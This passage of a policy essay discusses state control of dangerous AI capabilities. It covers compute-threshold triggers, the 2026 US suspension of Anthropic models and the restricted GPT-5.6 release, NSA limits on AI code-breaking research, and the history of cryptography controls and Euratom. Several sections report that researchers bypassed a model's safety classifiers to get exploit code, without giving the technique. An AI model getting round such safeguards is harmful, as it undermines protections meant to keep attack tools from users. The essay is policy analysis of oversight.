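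Tripling is close to the best recent estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several of them. One is based on 231 language models trained between 2012 and 2023. Another is based on the falling price of running open-weight models that reach a fixed score on hard science questions, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a much higher figure by looking for individual models that matched earlier ones with less computation, but it has few data points and calls the method quite unreliable.

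| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Trigger after two years, from 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training of 231 language models | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.4) | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Price of running open-weight models | 3.2-fold (1.5 to 6.8) | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Direct comparison of single models | About 10-fold (2 to 400) | 10²⁵ |

Lowering the trigger at a single yearly rate may also be a mistake. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examine an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. They tested the main inventions of those years on small models and added the rest from published research, but could account for less than a 100-fold gain, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Most of the improvement seems to come from algorithms that help large runs much more than small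 ones. So a trigger might have to fall quickly near the frontier and more slowly once it reached the runs that universities and small firms can afford.

How many developers would each threshold catch? Leading companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs, so any count needs some guesswork. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in front, names Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft as other American developers of frontier models, and gives DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as Chinese examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose, then, that the three leaders now train at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the other three Americans are a year behind at 4 × 10²⁶, and the two Chinese companies are two years behind at 8 × 10²⁵. (These sizes are invented for illustration.)

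| Years from now | Trigger, if lowered threefold a year | Caught by the lowered trigger, if runs stay the same size | Caught by a fixed 10²⁷ trigger, if runs grow fivefold a year | Caught if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In this example, a fixed trigger covers all eight developers within two years because everyone's runs grow. The regulator would have to raise the trigger fivefold a year to keep covering only the leaders, or lower it threefold a year to keep covering the same capability. After two years, the triggers under these two policies would differ by a factor of 225, and a mandate worded only as "10²⁷, adjusted as necessary" doesn't specify which policy to follow.

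The test in MacAskill's note for Forethought depends on a training run's aim as well as whether it exceeds the trigger threshold, so exceeding the threshold doesn't by itself put a run under the monopoly. A falling threshold first brings more runs under supervision, and exclusive control spreads only if the supervisor starts refusing permission.

### An enforcer that interprets the boundary

The supervisor would have wide discretion to refuse. The 90% interval for the efficiency estimate based on running costs, 1.54-fold to 6.75-fold a year, would justify any trigger between 4.2 × 10²⁶ and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, a 19-fold range. An official who wanted a wider mandate could pick the high estimate and cite respectable research. The supervisor would have even more discretion in judging what a run is for, or whether a bypassed safeguard is serious.

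The American government used this kind of discretion in its dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. The dealings began with an executive order that, on its face, covered only one danger, cyberattacks. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It told several agencies to develop classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose which partners got early access. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected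 it because he feared it would stifle innovation.

The order also states that it authorises no compulsory licensing. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that it still creates something a compulsory system would need, a government test for whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* finds that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long access can be restricted to trusted partners, so the government and a willing developer could maintain that restriction indefinitely. In theory, an unwilling developer could release the model publicly.

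### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, before this process existed, the government directed Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

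An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The executive order had given that department only a consultative role in designing the tests. The department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The law lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off all foreigners.

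The concern turned out to be Amazon's report about Fable's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's less capable models.

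Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. The result is strong evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. It is weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights, and officials might reasonably worry that a small hole in the classifiers would lead to a larger one. Still, a rule that removes a model for doing what Haiku 4.5 can do is no longer a rule about frontier hacking. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases.

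The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so a dispute about a narrow bypass left a general product slightly worse at ordinary programming, at least until Anthropic loosened the safeguards on later models.

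### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, designed to be fast and cheap. OpenAI had judged that even the strongest version, Sol, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks, and fell short of the company's Critical level. OpenAI complied but objected to making this kind of government access process the "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

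In mid-July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration was now choosing who could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

The voluntary framework might have settled which account was right, but officials had no plans to publish it when they showed a draft to selected companies on 4 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that the executive order didn't require them to. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked for its publication in a letter that Semafor obtained, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy went to court for it. The government handed over 132 pages of records, but these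 revealed very little of the framework, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still couldn't tell which models the framework covered. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that by early November the White House's cyber office had declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy.

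### Lasting control or a short emergency

Critics from both sides of American politics call this a licensing system. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation complained in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew the requirements for approval. The Center for American Progress thinks that the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's consent was therefore voluntary in name only. In a separate dispute, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. According to the Brennan Center, allies of the administration deny that this dispute influenced the June directive. Because the reasons for the directive are secret, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

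A kinder interpretation is that officials handled an emergency clumsily. They had heard of a hole in the safeguards around the strongest hacking model on the market, their testing process was weeks from completion, and they used the only tool they had. They lifted the measure after 18 days, once Anthropic had made a fairly small technical change. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

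Both companies got their products back on the market within three weeks, which favours the kinder interpretation for these particular models. But the government can still do the same again and hasn't said when it would, and Anthropic has promised it expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. If a company released a covered model over official objections and suffered no penalty, that would be good evidence that the system is voluntary. Until then, critics have the stronger argument about where the power now lies, though they can't show that officials have used it to take over general AI.

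The restriction spread for two reasons. The hacking skill was inside general models, so withdrawing it also took away help with translation and tax questions. One department could also decide by itself how serious a bypass had to be. Falling training thresholds played no part, because the government never used a training threshold.

### What a statute would have to settle

Anthropic, its critics and several members of Congress all want Congress to write rules for such cases. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority, the names of the responsible agencies and officials, and a route of appeal. They also asked how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness and from a capability that creates unacceptable risk. A statute that kept a mandate narrow would have to settle much the same questions by listing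 the capabilities it covers, setting a test for each, and naming who decides disputes.

A list constrains officials only if they can't bypass it. The June order covered only cyber capabilities, but it did not limit the export-control law that Commerce apparently used. A statute would therefore have to make its own procedure the only way to restrict a model because of its dangerous capabilities. Congress could still allow emergency additions to the list that expire unless it approves them, much as changes to the threshold expire after thirty days in MIRI's draft.

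The test should probably measure how much a model adds to what people can already do. Anthropic has proposed such a test for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily others could discover the technique. Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first criterion.

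But a test that measures only the latest increase in danger can let the total build up. If every release may be 20% more dangerous than the best model already available, ten releases can multiply the danger by 1.2¹⁰, or about six. So the statute would also need a fixed limit for the worst capabilities. The companies drafting the test would also have to pass it, which is a reason for someone else to make the final decision on its content.

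Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could train a model to do badly on them. That doesn't justify hiding which capabilities the tests cover, what score triggers a restriction or what happens next. Hiding those details also favours large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview, so the firms least able to cope with a surprise are the most likely to face one.

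The judge has to be separate from the enforcer, or Hobbes's warning about final judges applies in full. The June order says it creates no right enforceable in court. An affected company would need notice of the reasons, a chance to submit technical evidence and a deadline for the decision, all of which the senators asked about. In an emergency, the government could act first and justify itself to a court within days. The court would need technical evidence from someone other than the two parties, which may be becoming harder to get. In a U.S. Senate letter (2026), Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that officials had told the federal testing centre to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

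All of this was a dispute about licensing, because no one had a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their models and continued to compete, while the government temporarily decided who could use them. The Commerce Department sells no AI, so it gained no customers by stopping Fable. But a monopoly that enforced the limits of its own mandate, like MacAskill's project, would weaken a possible rival whenever it interpreted that mandate broadly.

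Foreign competition also gave Washington a reason to relent that a worldwide monopolist would lack. The senators wrote that one Chinese AI developer's shares roughly doubled after the suspension, and they warned that customers who couldn't rely on American models would switch to Chinese ones. If a treaty had put every country's strongest models under the same body, those customers would have had no other supplier to switch to.

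## The American restriction on AI code-breaking research

In June 2026 the US government decided who could use two finished AI models. By the autumn, according to several news reports, the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the leading AI companies to stop researching how to use AI to break encryption. As far as is publicly known, this is the closest any state has come to exclusive control of a single dangerous AI capability. But much of this account comes from anonymous sources, and the agency hasn't published any rules.

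### What is on the record

Anthropic was still publishing its attacks in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack on HAWK and another on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. When Anthropic and OpenAI later found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on, they told the government instead of the public.

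| Date (2026) | Event | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| From summer | AI companies tell the NSA about their progress in code-breaking | Unnamed sources for the date; Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they reported weaknesses |
| October | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| November | Google brings its own almost to a standstill | Two unnamed sources |
| By early December | OpenAI pauses too | Unnamed sources |
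| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to new encryption, citing the companies' discoveries | The NSA |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI announce that they found weaknesses and restricted access to them | Both companies |
| 6 December | Reuters reports that the NSA is considering stricter rules | Two unnamed sources |

According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The New York Times broke the news on 3 December. Neither side had confirmed or denied the request, but Axios and Reuters have since reported it too, so it very probably happened.

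It is less certain how far the companies complied. VandeHei wrote on 6 December that it was unclear whether all of them had, while Reuters's sources said the same day that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused. On 30 November, well after its reported pause, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newest encryption, though it may have finished the work earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI also write in their joint statement that they test their models' code-breaking abilities before release, which would be hard to do under a complete halt.

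The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. Its two signatories say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and are adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, praised the companies' cooperation in a statement quoted in *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), but he didn't mention a pause either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming one when he said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

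### The rules under consideration

*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, describes three NSA proposals. People in the AI industry would need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work. Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would see any significant finding first. The agency has shared the proposals with the companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether they would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

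Of the six features that define a narrow mandate, none is fully settled.

| Feature | What the reports indicate | What is missing or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | AI-assisted code-breaking | Definitions of "sensitive" work and "significant" findings |
| Holder | Companies keep their models, and the NSA supervises | Whether the NSA would do the work itself with the companies' best models |
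| End | Nothing | Any date or condition |
| Outside review | Nothing | Any court, legislature or panel that could overrule the agency |
| Exit | The pause began as a request | Whether a company could refuse, and at what price |
| Access to the good uses | The NSA warns the public and advises on replacements | Any route for universities or foreign researchers |

The clearance rule comes closest to a monopoly. The companies would still own the capability, but the government would choose who could use it, and the NSA's own code-breakers presumably already have clearances. If officials approved only a few outsiders, the agency could gain nearly sole control without claiming it. Private employees often need clearances to work on government contracts, but Reuters notes that officials have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

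Limits on customers are much milder. Anthropic already blocks some cybersecurity requests, and the joint statement commits both companies to similar safeguards for cryptography. The effect of the NSA's first look depends on when a company may warn the public. The NSA gets a head start if the company may do so a month later, but it gets a veto if the company must wait for permission.

The boundary is also likely to cause trouble, because a model that proves theorems may find an attack on encryption that nobody asked for. Officials could let the mathematics continue and accept some accidental discoveries, or treat a good deal of pure mathematics as sensitive. VandeHei also reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, the agency's influence already extends beyond any mandate over code-breaking. It isn't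 entirely clear why officials keep this regulation quiet.

There is some outside review of the findings, but none of the restriction. Schneier (2026) explains in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that cryptographers have formed a Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess results that AI discovers. The group can review only what somebody shows it. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that the experts who know about the secret findings are sworn to silence and would lose access to further information if they talked.

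### What a delay would buy

The case for the restriction is that weak encryption takes a long time to replace. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, relies on mathematical problems that should be hard even for a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses they found don't affect the official American standards for it. Both companies had planned to move their own systems over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that operators of national security systems were already facing a deadline of 1 January. Most hospitals and small banks will need more time than an AI company.

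Suppose a bank completes the change at the end of 2027, and a foreign laboratory would have had a working attack by the middle of that year. A six-month delay would protect all the bank's digital signatures, which prove that a payment order or software update is genuine, because a forged signature is worthless once nobody accepts the old scheme. The delay would do much less to protect messages that somebody has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a 2 December release in which the NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. A medical record intercepted in 2026 would become readable only six months later than otherwise, while the patient may want it kept secret for life.

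A pause in America can have even this effect only if it slows somebody abroad, which it can do mainly by leaving spies less to steal. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The best reason to want a pause as well as secrecy is that secrecy protects the methods only while security holds, whereas research that hasn't been done can't be stolen.

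A public warning also shows rivals where to look. The NSA and two other federal offices named no algorithm when they announced on 2 December that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Within two days, by Soghoian's account, the programmer Filippo Valsorda had inferred from the NSA's advice that the secret attack might run on ordinary computers against 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet. Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one such curve was broken, though cryptographers may call a curve broken when an attack is merely faster than it should be. If Valsorda and Schneier are right, foreign laboratories now know which problem to give their models.

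The silence also makes the repair harder. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards for encryption, told organisations on 3 December to speed up the change and start with critical systems, but it didn't identify the weak algorithms (NIST 2026). Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the work and take important systems down in the process. A hospital that knew which of its systems used the weakest scheme could replace that one first and test the rest properly.

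Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts secrecy about specific findings while people repair their systems. In an essay for Fortune, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, objects to slowing the research itself. Encryption earns trust by surviving attacks, she argues, and nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though it isn't obvious that a pause would hurt its sales.)

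Her argument is strongest for the algorithms meant to replace older encryption such as RSA, which is based on multiplying primes. The new algorithms are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Schneier considers them easier targets than RSA because mathematicians have studied them for less time. NIST remains confident in its new standards. But if they have a flaw, it would be much better to learn of it in early 2027 than after every bank has switched, and the companies have reportedly paused the research that would find it. A pause limited to attacks on the old algorithms would keep most of the security benefit while letting people test the new ones. Nothing in the reports indicates that the NSA has considered this.

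### The sword and the shield

The NSA intercepts and decodes foreign communications as well as protecting American ones. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Soghoian's complaint to Reuters that outsiders can't tell which of these two missions, "the sword or the shield", is in charge. When a weakness that should worry the defenders is useful to the eavesdroppers, the same director has to choose between them.

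The NSA played both roles when IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the official American cipher for unclassified data in 1977. The agency checked that the cipher would resist the attacks the agency knew about. It also persuaded IBM that a 56-bit key was long enough. Such a key has 2⁵⁶, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, possible values, and the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman protested that an intelligence agency could afford a machine to try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours.

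Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that the AI companies reported. Nobody without access to classified information can say. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws it discovers, but he thinks it leans towards secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. In the agency's favour, it warned the public within months of the companies' reports, sooner than they expected. It had good reason to, since two companies had found weaknesses separately and a third party might do the same. The NSA would have less reason to warn the public of a weakness that it expected no one else to find for ten years. Under a first-look rule without a deadline for disclosure, the public would never learn how the agency had decided.

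The clearance rule would hurt foreign researchers most. American AI companies employ experts from many countries. One of Reuters's two sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. The companies would have to seek exemptions or limit the research to American staff. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed AES, which replaced DES after an open international competition. Under such a rule, neither could have helped an American AI company test it.

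### Earlier attempts to control cryptography

Soghoian expects the restrictions to fail whatever the NSA's motives, because foreign companies will do the research that Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic had so far lost nearly two months of work to the restrictions, when by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

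Governments have kept mathematical secrets for useful lengths of time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who worked for the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, devised the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reinvented it in 1977. An attack called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes in a message affect its encrypted form, stayed hidden for longer. IBM's designers knew of it by 1974 and kept quiet after consulting the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in about 1990.

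Four years would be enough to replace much of the world's weak encryption, and sixteen would be plenty. But few people outside government studied codes in the 1970s. Two companies using AI found weaknesses separately within months, so such a secret will probably last a much shorter time now. Soghoian is right about a lasting monopoly, but the defenders may need only a year or two.

The NSA's attempts to restrain academics went badly. In 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the main American society of electrical engineers that presenting papers on cryptography to foreigners could break the law on arms exports. He wrote as a private citizen, but many researchers took it as a threat from the agency. Hellman presented his group's work anyway, with the support of Stanford's lawyers. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who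 had applied for a patent on an encryption device. He could have gone to prison for discussing his own invention, and foreign cryptographers now fear being in much the same position. His university protested, newspapers took up the case, and the government withdrew the order within months.

Persuasion worked a little better. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. This is the closest precedent for the proposed first look, except that authors could ignore the NSA's advice. Some complied, but a single leak could defeat the arrangement. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

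By the 1990s the government was trying to control products. It generally let companies export mass-market software only with keys of about 40 bits, and the machine that broke DES, which tested some 9 × 10¹⁰ keys a second, could have tried every 40-bit key in

2⁴⁰ ÷ (9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 12 seconds.

In 1993 the US government also promoted the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while government agencies kept copies of the keys. A year later Matt Blaze of AT&T found a way for users to defeat the government's access, and hardly anybody bought the chip. The export limits failed more slowly, as foreign firms sold stronger encryption, programmers copied it across borders, and American companies lobbied for the right to compete. In the late 1990s federal judges ruled that the government couldn't require a licence to publish encryption code.

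The NSA is in a stronger position today. In the 1970s anyone with enough talent could do the work without special equipment, whereas the most powerful AI code-breaking now seems to depend on a few companies with enormous data centres, few enough for the agency to contact them all. The industry also has less reason to fight, because no AI company relies on breaking encryption for its income, whereas software companies in the 1990s wanted to sell strong encryption. And the government is now urging the public to adopt stronger encryption, which should win it more cooperation than the Clipper chip did. These advantages will last only until cheaper models can do the same work.

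The export limits also show the risk of controls that have no end date. In August 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez broke a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, which showed that keys within the limit no longer protected secrets from a determined amateur. The government relaxed the rules in stages but didn't drop most of them until January 2000.

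## What Euratom and the nuclear fuel banks show

Governments have found it much easier to keep uranium under one authority than to do the same with mathematics. Since 1958 the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has formally owned most of the civil plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states, while power companies use it. Two fuel banks, in Kazakhstan and Siberia, store reactor fuel so that countries have less reason to build plants that could also make material for bombs. Both arrangements restrict the most dangerous part of a technology and leave its benefits widely available, which is also the aim of a narrow-mandate monopoly on AI.

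### The line drawn in 1946

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then at the US State Department, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal proposed dividing nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. The dangerous activities were mining and enriching uranium, making plutonium and studying bombs, and only an international authority would do them. Countries and companies could do the rest. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and even operate power stations, as long as the authority had first "denatured" the fuel.

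Denaturing means mixing in another isotope (a form of the same element with a different atomic weight) that spoils the material for bombs but not for reactors. Ordinary chemistry can't separate isotopes, so reversing the process would take a large, conspicuous plant. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium but not for plutonium. The isotope meant to spoil plutonium, plutonium-240, makes a bomb harder to design and less predictable, but a competent state can still build one. Within two weeks of the report's publication, the State Department released a statement in which scientists warned that denaturing could not remove the danger by itself. In 1962 the US successfully tested a bomb made from what it later called reactor-grade plutonium.

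This moved the boundary a long way. Every ordinary uranium reactor produces plutonium, so power stations that the 1946 plan would have left to individual countries turned out to need inspectors. The data filters and removable modules that researchers have tried on small AI models offer a similar hope. If they failed on frontier models, companies on the safe side of a capability boundary would have a forbidden capability. A mandate that relies on such a technique should state what happens if it doesn't work.

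### Ownership without possession

The six countries that founded Euratom (Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany) limited common ownership to certain materials. Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) makes special fissile materials (plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) the property of the Community. Article 87 gives whoever has properly acquired them an unlimited right to use and consume them, subject to safeguards (the inspections and accounts that show nobody has diverted material), health and safety rules, and the powers of a supply agency. National law governs the ownership of everything else, including natural uranium.

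The Community owns the material but takes none of the financial risk. If a company holds enriched uranium worth €10 million and the price falls to €8 million, the company bears the loss, and it keeps the gain if the price rises. For most purposes, then, the company is in the position of an owner. The Community's title mainly supports its say over where the material goes. A company that breaks the safeguards rules can lose the material.

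The Euratom Supply Agency has more power, at least on paper. Article 57 of the Treaty gives it a right of option, so producers in the member states must offer it their ores and nuclear materials before they use, move or store them. Under Articles 52 and 64, only the Agency may conclude supply contracts for material from inside or outside the Community.

In return, the Agency has to treat users equally. It must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it, and it may not favour one lawful use over another. If supplies run short, it shares them out in proportion to the orders. If one company orders 100 tonnes and another orders 300, but only 200 are available, the first gets 50 tonnes and the second gets 150.

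In some cases, a user can also bypass the Agency's monopoly without its country leaving the treaty. If the European Commission, Euratom's executive, finds that the Agency can't deliver within a reasonable time, or can do so only at an excessive price, the user may buy directly from abroad for a year. The Commission can extend that period.

### How France's monopoly became narrower

France pushed hardest for the monopoly during the negotiations of 1955 to 1957. According to Deschamps, in *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation argued that a monopoly would guarantee access for all without discrimination and allow effective checks on how members used the material. Without such checks, the delegation argued, the Americans would either refuse to cooperate or impose their own. Deschamps thinks France cared more about preventing West Germany from developing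 an independent nuclear industry and about getting cheap material for its own plants.

France's partners had some reason to be suspicious. In December 1956 France asked for ten years of preferential supply, an exception to the equality it had been defending. West Germany, wanting to promote its own industry, objected. France then insisted that Euratom's ownership and monopoly were not negotiable, but accepted that members could buy elsewhere if Euratom's supplies were insufficient, too expensive or offered on terms different from those of the world market. The first two exceptions survive in the user's right to buy directly. The argument over ownership lasted until February 1957, when the six governments limited Euratom's ownership to special fissile materials.

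The narrow scope and the exit came from a bargain between states that distrusted each other, and West Germany was strong enough to insist on them. The smaller founders in MacAskill's draft AI treaty would have much less leverage over the US.

### The military exception

Euratom safeguards don't cover material that a member state is processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment under an operational plan. The Community owns only material subject to safeguards, so it doesn't own a state's weapons material. France tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, two years after the Euratom Treaty took effect.

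The European Court of Justice later read the exception broadly. From 1962 to 1996 the British navy trained people for its nuclear submarines on a small reactor at Greenwich. When the reactor closed, the Commission asked for data on the disposal of its radioactive waste, arguing that radiation endangers the public whatever its source. Britain refused. In 2005 the Court held that the whole Treaty covers only civil activities, according to a summary by InforMEA, a legal database run with the United Nations.

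Vitalik Buterin expects governments to exempt their armed forces from AI rules, and Euratom has a similar exemption for military nuclear material. Such an exemption would do far more damage to an AI monopoly, because an army's copy of a hacking model could be copied again and end up anywhere, while the material in a French bomb can't also fuel a power station.

### What the courts did with the monopoly

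The Treaty said that the governments' Council "may confirm" the supply rules seven years after 1 January 1958, and that if it didn't, new rules "shall be adopted". The Council did neither, and from 1965 France stopped telling the Agency about its dealings in enriched uranium and plutonium, arguing that the old rules had lapsed. According to InforMEA's summary of the case, the Court disagreed in 1971, holding that members had given powers to a Community of unlimited duration and could take them back only under an express provision of the Treaty.

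France had broken the monopoly it once called non-negotiable, and it lost in court because of a gap in the Euratom treaty. MacAskill's draft AI treaty has the same gap, so a court that followed this precedent would probably keep his temporary arrangement in force after its deadline.

The Court's interpretation of the Treaty also let the monopoly grow. In 1993 the German power company Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems agreed to buy 400 tonnes of cheap natural uranium from British Nuclear Fuels. When the Agency asked about its origin, the seller said it came from the former Soviet Union, probably Russia. The Agency signed the contract on condition that the uranium came from somewhere else. Lippe-Ems complained that nothing in the Treaty's supply rules authorised a policy of diversifying suppliers, let alone a ceiling of 20 to 25% on imports from the former Soviet states.

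The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994* (1994) rejected the complaint. It held that the exclusive right to conclude contracts included the right to refuse them or attach conditions, and that unusually cheap Russian uranium could give one user a privileged position over the others. The European courts upheld the decision in 1997 and 1999. A rule meant to give every user fair access had become a reason to refuse one user cheap uranium. The policy may have been wise, given how much trouble dependence on Russia later caused, but it was not in the Treaty.

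A dispute over Brazilian uranium shows the limits of the Community's ownership rights. Industrias Nucleares do Brasil had uranium enriched in Germany as part of a deal with an American trading company, Nuexco, which then went bankrupt. The Brazilian company claimed it still owned the uranium because European rules had prevented ownership from passing to anyone else. A Texas power company and the Swiss bank UBS also claimed it. The September 2006 ruling, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Uranium enrichment comes within "processing" under Euratom Treaty* (2006), held that enrichment counts as processing. Under the Treaty, processing contracts are exempt from the supply monopoly, and the Community does not own foreign material that is processed and then sent back abroad.

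Enrichment is the step that worried Acheson and Lilienthal most, but a customer who brings its own uranium to a European plant can sign the contract itself and only has to notify the Agency. The material stays under safeguards while it is in Europe. Euratom therefore relies on inspectors to prevent misuse, and its sole right to sign contracts is mostly a tool of supply policy.

### A monopoly that mostly countersigns

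The Euratom Supply Agency rarely buys or sells nuclear materials itself. Buyers and sellers negotiate their own contracts and submit them to the Agency, which signs or refuses within ten working days unless it needs more information. If it refuses or imposes conditions, it must give reasons, and the parties can appeal to the Commission. The Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 259 transactions in 2024, about one per working day. The European Union's official profile, *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*, lists 17 staff.

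The Agency also has no income that would grow with its powers. The founders intended to charge a fee on each transaction, but in 1960 the Council postponed it indefinitely, and the EU budget has paid for the Agency ever since. MacAskill's project, by contrast, would sell access to AI and pay its shareholders.

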